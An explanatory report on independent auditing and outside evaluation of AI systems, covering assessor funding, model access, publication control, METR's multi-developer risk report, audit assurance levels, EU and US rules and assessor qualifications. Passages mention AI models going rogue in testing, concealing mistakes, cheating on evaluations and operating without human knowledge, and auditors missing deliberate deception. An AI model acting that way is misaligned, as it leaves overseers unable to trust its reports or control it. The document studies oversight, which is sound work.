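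The same week, David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he had written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and cited its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He told Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

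An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. According to Constantin, OpenAI also said it was keeping its models' abilities within what it can handle safely. Only this last measure would obviously slow a launch, and OpenAI itself would judge when it applied.

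This is one former employee's account, and Robinson led work on transparency, so he may have seen more of the reports than of the tests behind them. But his complaint is about pace and culture, which a safety framework does little to control. A company can follow every step of its review process and still give reviewers too little time to do it well. JPMorgan's reviewers also seem to have had too little time.

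### Whether outsiders can rely on internal testing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams should remain central to testing because they know their systems and how they built them, while the outside field is "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. Outside assessors also lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum concludes that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they are the companies that outsiders would examine, but NTIA, which has no such interest, had also found in 2024 that internal evaluation was more mature.

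Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that no internal function can give outsiders credible assurance. In a footnote, they conclude that internal audit teams do not meet that standard on their own, even though these teams have some independence from product teams and companies may call them "independent". Their reasons, which resemble Myers's, are that a close-knit team shares blind spots and that the company's wish for an early release pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon.

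The paper's best evidence comes from other industries. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. The disasters show that expert internal engineers are not enough to reassure the public, but they do not prove that AI companies' tests are wrong. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from more outside auditing, just as the Forum's members might gain from less.

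The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because finding faults and convincing outsiders are different tasks. The Forum's evidence is about finding faults and leaves the objection about incentives unanswered. Brundage and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether outsiders should take a company's word for its own safety.

Outside audits still depend on good internal testing. In the lightest proposed audit, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the auditor could miss a careless internal test. At the next level, which takes months, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and records of decisions, and interview staff about whether practice matches policy. This work is much easier if the internal team keeps complete records, including warnings that executives overruled.

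## Outside assessors: who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

An outside assessor may need the developer's money, its permission to see the model and its permission to publish. Suppose the sepsis vendor shows a hospital a favourable report from a testing firm. Before relying on it, the hospital should ask:

- Who chose the firm?
- Who pays it, and does the fee depend on the result?
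- Who decided what it would test?
- What could it see, and for how long?
- Could the vendor edit or block the report?
- Does the firm need the vendor's goodwill for its next job?

An assessor can be independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a firm that refuses all payment may still have agreed to let the vendor approve its report, while a well-paid firm may be free to publish whatever it likes.

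The table shows who typically pays, grants access and controls publication for four kinds of assessor. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. The government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A notified body is a certification body that an EU country has authorised to assess products under EU law.

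| Question | Paid contractor | METR | Government institute | EU notified body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The developer | METR and the developer agree to work together | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer, from an approved list |
| Who pays? | The developer | Donors, though developers supply free model use | Taxpayers | The developer |
| Who sets the scope and access? | The contract | Negotiation | Negotiation | Mostly the law |
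| Who can hold back findings? | Often the developer | The developer, for its own confidential information | Depends on the agreement | The body reports refused certificates to the authorities |
| Does it need the developer's goodwill? | Yes, for future fees and access | Yes, for future access | Yes, for future access | For future fees |

A developer can stop working with any of the first three and keep selling its model. If the law requires a certificate from a notified body, the developer also needs the assessor, although it can still look for a more accommodating one.

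### Money

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, sets out its funding rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It charges clients a fair market price and refuses any job in which payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a client stay out of that client's evaluation.

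Developers can adopt similar rules. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it never makes payment contingent on the results.

These rules prevent the crudest conflict of interest, in which an assessor earns a bonus for a pass, but a client can still threaten to leave, as DeAngelo described in auditing. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI and add that an assessor may worry about losing future access as well as future fees.

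METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. It relies mainly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its backers include several foundations and the UK's AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant assessment.

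Developers give METR a large amount of free model use, which goes toward research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is worth money, and a developer could withdraw it. METR could use its donations to pay to use any public model, but only the developer can let it test an unreleased one. A wealthy nonprofit therefore depends on developers much more for access than for money.

Publicly funded assessors also don't need to charge AI companies fees, but governments have other interests in those companies. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. A minister who hopes for investment from a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if the scientists at AISI have none. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to ask who at the institute can stop a report, though it does not show that anyone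 has stopped one.

An assessor's owners can also give it a conflict of interest. In early 2025 the US institute appointed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, as its first independent model evaluator. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. That June, Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale. A rule that only stopped Scale's testers from holding shares in developers would not have covered this conflict.

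Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far, but the proposal calls it unpredictable and too small to support the field. With a common fund, no single company could punish a critical assessor by withholding payment. But the contributors might all prefer lenient assessors, so the fund would need managers they could not replace. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money, which would make it harder to keep the managers independent of the companies.

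### Access and time

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an assessor of the sepsis model could enter patient records and read the resulting risk scores. Grey-box access would also reveal part of the calculation behind each score, and white-box access would reveal the whole model. The assessor might separately receive training data, documents and logs, or interview staff. To discover that the model relies on antibiotic prescriptions, a black-box tester would have to change one input at a time and watch the score, while someone with the vendor's list of inputs might notice it in minutes.

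Most outside assessors of frontier models had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in late 2025. They rarely had access for more than a few weeks, and often for only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. In a questionnaire published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, answers about the longest continuous period of pre-release access included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks".

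Assessors can lose more time once testing begins. Brundage and colleagues describe strict limits on the number of questions an assessor may put to a model, and faults that appear only after hours of testing. Developers also update models during an evaluation, which can invalidate results already collected. Companies often decline to promise not to train on the test questions. The assessor may then have to write new questions for the next model, since a good score on the old ones might only show that the model had already seen them.

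These conditions were still common a year later. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as reliant on the goodwill of a small group of valuable companies. It also warns that "embedded" assessors, who work inside those companies on the developer's terms, may examine mainly the questions that interest the developer. The Alignment Research Center had cited the New York Federal Reserve's teams inside banks as a good example. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them for asking unwelcome questions.

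Researchers who have no agreement with a company can choose their own questions, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they may lose their accounts or face legal threats for probing its models. These risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith research. Such a promise would help researchers test public products but would not give them access to unreleased models.

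An outside assessor's access to a model often depends on the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). METR could test those models without permission, but only after their release, when it was too late for a warning to affect the decision to release them.

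Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving assessors access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and an assessor who works for several developers could carry secrets from one to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that METR keeps from most of its staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

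Developers can reduce these risks while still giving assessors access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors work at the company's offices or on computers the company monitors. But the company should not be able to watch or influence the tests themselves, because it could then prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that keeps both the model and the test questions private, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

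### Control over publication

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire gave companies several options for describing their publication terms. Under the least restrictive, evaluators may publish after the model's release without asking for permission. Under another, they may publish after the company has reviewed the report and possibly removed passages. A company can also commit in advance to reprint an independent report in full, or review the report and publish it itself.

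OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors in November 2025. Under one agreement, an assessor may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information. The assessor must submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing it. Confidential information includes the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

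OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as printed requires its approval without limiting the grounds for refusal. An assessor who found that an unreleased model concealed its mistakes would therefore depend on OpenAI's good faith to be allowed to tell the public. OpenAI cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI lets assessors publish, but not how often it refuses or what earlier drafts contained.

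The terms in another excerpt are more generous. Most information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret, and researchers may publish non-commercial results from OpenAI's publicly released version. An assessor with these terms could repeat a test on the public model and publish the new result. If OpenAI had fixed a fault found in the earlier test before release, the public would be safer but would not learn how close the company had come to releasing a faulty model.

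Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. OpenAI has at least disclosed some of its terms. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, so readers could not question them.

Some secrecy protects the public, since a report on whether a model can help make a weapon may contain useful instructions. In a paper summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details and material that would spoil future tests. Redacting on these grounds is better than giving the developer a general right of approval, because the assessor can explain what kind of material is missing and why.

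On 28 May 2026, OpenAI followed its contract excerpts with a guide to outside evaluations. According to *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026), the guide covers safeguards, the validity of tests and "harnesses", the software through which a model uses tools and carries out long tasks. Such guidance can make assessors more likely to find a problem, but the contract terms have more influence on whether anyone else hears about it.

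### METR's agreement with four developers

In a past statement about its role, METR called its tests with developers informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. By 2026 it had obtained much better terms, and it published an unusually frank account of the limits of those terms.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their raw written reasoning, and supplied confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential facts it could disclose.

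Unlike some earlier agreements, this one gave the companies no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. The companies could still influence what readers learned in other ways.

Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether any did. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst private reports left, the public report could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look better than it is.

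Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful writer might cut such a claim for that reason alone, but METR may not have held flattering claims to the same standard, since it said its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, although a customer choosing between them would want those comparisons.

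METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future. Its account is credible because it had little to gain from admitting these things. The account is also the clearest evidence available that an assessor can refuse a company's money and still soften what it publishes. In DeAngelo's terms, relying on donations removed one threat to the chance that METR would report a problem, but its need for future access was still a threat.

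### Standards for independence

Assessors would be in a stronger position if they all insisted on the same terms. Eight organisations, including METR, the research institute RAND and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce announced the forum's public launch in San Diego, with the release of AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations.

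According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also protects evaluators' freedom to decide what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour they are looking for and what counts as failure. A tester of the sepsis model could then insist on checking the timing of its alarms.

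The forum recommends its standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for contracts, but developers do not have to sign a contract that meets it. The standard will have most effect if the leading evaluators all turn down work that falls below it, because a developer would then gain little by looking for an evaluator that accepts weaker terms. Turning down work is hard for a small organisation whose staff want to test the newest model. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for the forum's founders, so their support for AEF-1 is not an outside endorsement.

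The paper also proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, while letting other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and banning all of them could leave too few people to do the work. Indirect holdings are harder to deal with, since an auditor may own part of a developer through a pension fund that tracks the stock market. A former employee of a private company may also have no quick way to sell their shares.

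Auditors should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If its clients all paid equal fees, an AI auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other customers. They also want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, because a firm that advises a developer on its safeguards may later have to judge its own advice.

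A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. It stops a new auditor from judging recent colleagues and makes it harder for a current one to please a future employer. The drawback is that the people who best understand a company's systems have often just left it. Brundage and colleagues would let them work on a narrow technical part of an audit led by someone else. The lead auditor could end up leading in name only if the former employee did all the real work, and one remedy is to make lead auditors personally sign their findings.

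### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues apply these rules more strictly as an audit's conclusions become more ambitious. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system from outside, with some internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Disclose conflicts of interest |
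| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' workings, internal records and staff | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | Cooling-off periods, several sources of income and disclosed terms |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception | Payment from someone other than the company |
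| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several separate teams, probably with government involvement |

The levels show how much readers of an audit must still take on trust. At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but the company could have a more dangerous system that it never mentioned. At the third, auditors would check the company's use of computing power to make sure that it had not secretly trained such a system.

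Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

The scheme does not require someone other than the company to pay for the audit until level 3. The audits that anyone could perform at the time would therefore allow the company to pay, which is the arrangement the authors trust least. They noted that letting companies choose their own auditors had caused recurring problems in other industries, and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are unpaid, which is stricter than the scheme on this point. The paper counts the first of these reviews, in 2025, among the earliest level 1 audits.

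### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wants companies to use outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes three purposes for them. An outsider can confirm the developer's work by checking its methods or repeating its tests, examine the same safety claim using a different method, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

For the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It wanted its findings confirmed, but few organisations other than the large laboratories could have repeated the work. Outside assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations in its final procedure and published its reasons for rejecting others.

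Having outsiders confirm a company's results makes sense when the experiment is too expensive to repeat, and it can catch careless work or an overstated conclusion. It is less likely to reveal something nobody at the company thought to examine. The Frontier Model Forum describes the second purpose as open-ended testing in which outsiders usually apply their own methods. In the model of correlated misses, these outsiders resemble a second team with different strengths.

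The Forum takes a reasonable position on method but leaves developers to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. Developers with something to hide are the most likely to decide against one, and voluntary assessment cannot solve that problem even if the assessors do their work well.

### Legal duties to use an outsider

The EU's AI Act lets the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or marking exams, for example, checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. The main exception is biometrics, which includes face recognition. The developer of a biometric system may assess it only if the developer has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, it must use an outside assessor called a notified body.

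AI in a product that already needs outside approval generally goes through the approval procedure for that product. In the EU, the sepsis model would almost certainly count as a medical device that a notified body must certify, so a hospital could ask to see the certificate.

To keep notified bodies independent, the Act bars them from helping to design, market or use the systems they assess, and from selling consultancy that could compromise their judgement. They can examine the developer's training and test data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the model itself. If a notified body refuses or withdraws a certificate, it must inform the authority that supervises it. These rules settle most of the hospital's questions about access and reporting, but the developer still chooses the body and pays its fee.

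The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for standalone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules that do not involve notified bodies. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, their developers should use independent external evaluators where they can find qualified ones. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and well qualified these evaluators should be.

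California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in evaluating a new model's catastrophic risks. It does not require developers to use outside assessors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure, through published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

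At the federal level, CAISI's testing of unreleased models began with voluntary agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and AISI found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. As of January 2026, developers could decline to take part, and those that agreed had considerable power over the terms.

New York City has a stricter rule, but it covers only certain automated hiring tools. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using these tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results before using the tool. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay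 the auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to please them.

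## What qualifies a person or body to assess AI systems

Independence makes an assessor more willing to report faults, but finding them takes skill. For most uses of AI, anyone can offer to test systems without passing an exam or holding a licence. Most existing certificates cover how an organisation manages AI, so they are weak evidence that the holder can test a model.

### What an assessor needs to know

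Testing the sepsis model well would take knowledge of statistics, machine learning, medicine, security and auditing.

The specification requires the model to catch 80% of cases, and the vendor reported 82% after it caught 410 of 500. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 85%. An assessor who knew no statistics would report a clear pass, instead of reporting that the model probably met the requirement and that the vendor needed to test more cases to be sure.

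Someone who knew machine learning would check whether any of the test patients were also in the training data, and would be suspicious of an input that gives away the answer, such as an antibiotic prescription. A ward doctor might not know about either problem but would see at once that an alarm is of little use after treatment has started.

Security matters because the assessor holds patient records and perhaps a copy of the model. It matters even more with AI agents, which take actions on a computer, because an assessor who sets up the test environment badly may give the agent access to real systems. Audit practice, the least technical of the five subjects, includes choosing which records to sample, judging when there is enough evidence for a conclusion, and recording the reasoning so that others can check it.

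Few people have all the knowledge needed to assess AI systems. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with people who assess AI for a living, describes two communities that each have half the expertise. People in one understand evidence, independence and what it means to take responsibility for a written opinion, while people in the other understand how AI systems fail.

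Standard tests also cannot easily replace knowledge of the field in which an AI system is used. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client in the car industry that worried its AI system might distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so her company had to devise a test. She added that the same product can need a quite different assessment if the customer sells it to children instead of adults.

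Brundage and colleagues expect that audits of frontier AI will, for now, need several organisations. A lead auditor would hire specialists, such as experts in biological weapons, and take responsibility for the whole report. For example, a large professional services firm could work with a small AI evaluator. The lead auditor would still need to know enough about each subject to recognise a poor specialist.

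### The example of financial auditing

In the United States, accountants who sign opinions on company accounts need a licence from a state board, which requires them to pass a national exam and have enough education and experience. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

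A licence is better evidence that auditors can find problems than that they will report them, because an exam can test whether accountants know the rules but not whether they will stand up to a valuable client. Enron's auditors, for example, were licensed. Inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) address part of that gap, because inspectors look at what auditors did on real audits.

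Financial auditors also have agreed accounting principles to audit against, so an examiner can ask how a company should record a lease and mark the answer right or wrong. An examiner couldn't do the same with a question about how many false alarms a hospital should tolerate, because there are no agreed criteria for the answer. Chowdhury told Fathom that she has to help every one of her clients define good performance. Without agreed criteria, an exam for AI assessors can cover methods and concepts but not the judgement that a client is paying for.

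Buyers of AI evaluations rely on reputation. According to Fathom, a very large company that wants one calls one of a few well-known assessors. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said he felt bad for clients because they cannot tell who is able to do the work. Someone can have an impressive online profile without ever having assessed an AI system.

There is little information about who these assessors are. BSI (2025), the British national standards body, reported that hundreds of firms offer AI assurance in the UK and that many of the services come from AI developers. It also reported a shortage of qualified auditors, which could exist alongside hundreds of firms if most of them are new to the work or do it as a sideline. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports, at least every quarter, on the number of auditors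 and the quality of their work.

### A standard for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, created demand for bodies to certify organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

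A certification body examines how the sepsis vendor manages AI, at the vendor's request, and issues a certificate. An accreditation body, which in many countries is a single national organisation, then checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial, and can use ISO/IEC 42006 to do so.

The rules on competence are in clause 7. In the final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote that February, the clause covers:

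- general technical competence, and how to determine the specific technical competence that the work requires (7.1)
- the people involved in certification, including how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience (7.2)
- the use of individual outside technical experts (7.3)
- personnel records (7.4)
- outsourcing (7.5)

The provision for outside experts is sensible because few certification bodies will employ specialists in both sepsis and credit scoring. The standard also covers how long an audit should take, which matters because a competent auditor can still miss a great deal in two days.

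These rules apply to bodies that certify management systems. A laboratory that measures the sepsis model's error rate or a team that tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon does not need to follow them. ISO notes that organisers of schemes for certifying AI products can incorporate the standard, but its competence requirements were written for auditing organisations.

BSI presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The standard will help customers who want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and know to ask whether the certifier is accredited, but it places no requirements on the many firms that sell other kinds of AI assessment. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if customers prefer accredited certifiers.

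### Certificates for individuals

PECB, a company that certifies people in ISO standards, offers one of the more demanding personal certificates, the Lead Auditor. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* requires candidates to have five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. They must also supply a CV and two references, sign a code of ethics, and score at least 70% on a three-hour multiple-choice exam.

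Five of the exam's seven parts cover auditing, from basic principles to running a programme of audits. One covers the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, and another introduces AI management and the main concepts of AI, including machine learning and neural networks. Candidates have to know about sampling and about technical verification as a way of collecting evidence, but no part is devoted to measuring how well a model performs. The activities that count towards the 300 hours include reviewing documents, visiting sites and leading a team, but not testing a model.

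The certificate lasts three years. To renew it, a Lead Auditor must pay a fee and report 90 hours of professional activity over that period, which can be audit work, private study or seminars.

Other organisations certify different skills. ISACA is a professional association for IT auditors, and the IAPP is one for people who work in privacy.

| Certificate | Entry requirement | What the exam covers | What it is evidence of |
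|---|---|---|---|
| PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Five years' experience and 300 hours of audit work | The standard, basic AI concepts and how to conduct an audit | Ability to audit how an organisation manages AI |
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | An existing audit qualification | AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | Ability to extend an IT audit to AI |
| ISTQB AI Testing | ISTQB's foundation certificate in software testing | Machine learning, data quality, performance measures and ways to test AI | Knowledge of how to test a model |
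| IAPP AI Governance Professional | None | AI law and policy, and the governance of development and use | Knowledge of the rules |

Of the four certificates, ISTQB's is the closest to ordinary testing, but a tester can earn it by passing exams, without ever having tested an AI system. A PECB Lead Auditor might discover that only the lead developer had approved the sepsis model's release, and an ISTQB tester might ask where the 10,000 patient records came from. The hospital would therefore learn most from a team whose members held different certificates, although none of the four requires any knowledge of sepsis.

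### Procedures instead of qualifications

Another way to improve assessments is to tell assessors what to do. *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, provides guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests on language models. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the EU.

An evaluator first writes down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, then looks for existing benchmarks that measure it. The evaluator chooses how to word the questions and runs a small trial to find mistakes before running the full test. If another AI model grades the answers, the evaluator compares a sample of its grades with human judgements. The evaluator also keeps complete logs and reads some of them, because an average score may not show that a model misunderstood the instructions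 or cheated.

Evaluators often try several wordings of a prompt to get the best performance from a model. Some then report the score from the same questions they used to choose the wording, which the network describes as among the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator tries 20 wordings that all work equally well. Luck alone will make the scores differ, and if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. Reporting that score would exaggerate the model's ability by about nine percentage points. To prevent this, the network recommends setting aside some of the questions for the final result only, and suggests 20% to 30% as a starting point.

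Detailed procedures can partly make up for the lack of qualifications. A hospital manager may be unable to judge a tester's knowledge of statistics but can ask whether the tester kept the final questions separate.

But the guidance excludes much of the work that needs the most skill, including red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the design of new tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It sets no qualifications for evaluators, so a beginner and an expert could both claim to have followed it. The network expects many outside evaluators to have little money, but it doesn't say which steps they should put first.

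### "Adequately qualified" evaluators in the EU

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to defining a qualified tester of models. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them, in addition to their own tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, published in July 2025, sets three conditions for adequate qualification:

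- significant expertise in the risk concerned, with skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect the developer's confidential information, if the evaluator needs access to it

Only the first condition concerns the ability to find faults. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives three examples of suitable backgrounds. One is a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years' work in a relevant field or, if the field is too new for that, equivalent experience from study or related work.

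The Code and PECB set requirements for different jobs. A doctoral student who invented a widely used test for deceptive behaviour would fit the Code's second example but would need several more years of work to become a PECB Lead Auditor. An experienced PECB Lead Auditor who had never evaluated a model would not meet the Code's first condition. A customer who sees only the words "qualified AI assessor" could easily hire someone qualified for the wrong job.

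A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's process. It is also excused if it searches early, promptly notifies any evaluators it identifies and still fails to appoint a qualified one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

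The second exemption is understandable, since a rule that nobody can follow would encourage developers to leave a voluntary code. But it also gives developers some control over whether they find qualified evaluators. A company that offers low fees and a tight deadline may attract none, and the company makes the first judgement of who is qualified. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's report on the model and could challenge a weak search, but it would need to know who else was available.

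Demand for outside evaluators could easily exceed supply. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. If ten companies each released two models a year and no exemption applied, they would need outside evaluators for 80 combinations of model and risk each year. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold at which the rules apply, unless the Commission raised it.

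Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and be independent of every AI provider. The Code requires an outside evaluator to be independent only of the model's developer and its subsidiaries and associates. A researcher who consults for one AI company could therefore evaluate a rival's model under the Code but not for the Commission. The Commission's stricter rule protects better against bias but excludes some of the people with the most relevant experience.

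Government testers also have to compete for those people. The chairs praised the UK's AI Security Institute for employing its own headhunters, hiring quickly and paying technical staff much more than is usual in government. It recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs wanted the AI Office to change its hiring rules and expand its safety unit to 100 people. The skill of a body like this may depend more on salaries and hiring speed than on formal qualifications.

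### New York City's bias auditors

New York City's hiring law requires a bias audit but does not say who is competent to perform it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the issues in the audit. The rule disqualifies people with certain ties to the tool, its vendor or the employer, but it does not require an auditor to have any training, experience or certificate. A member of the public had argued that the city should regulate auditors as well, in one of the 19 online comments on DCWP's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

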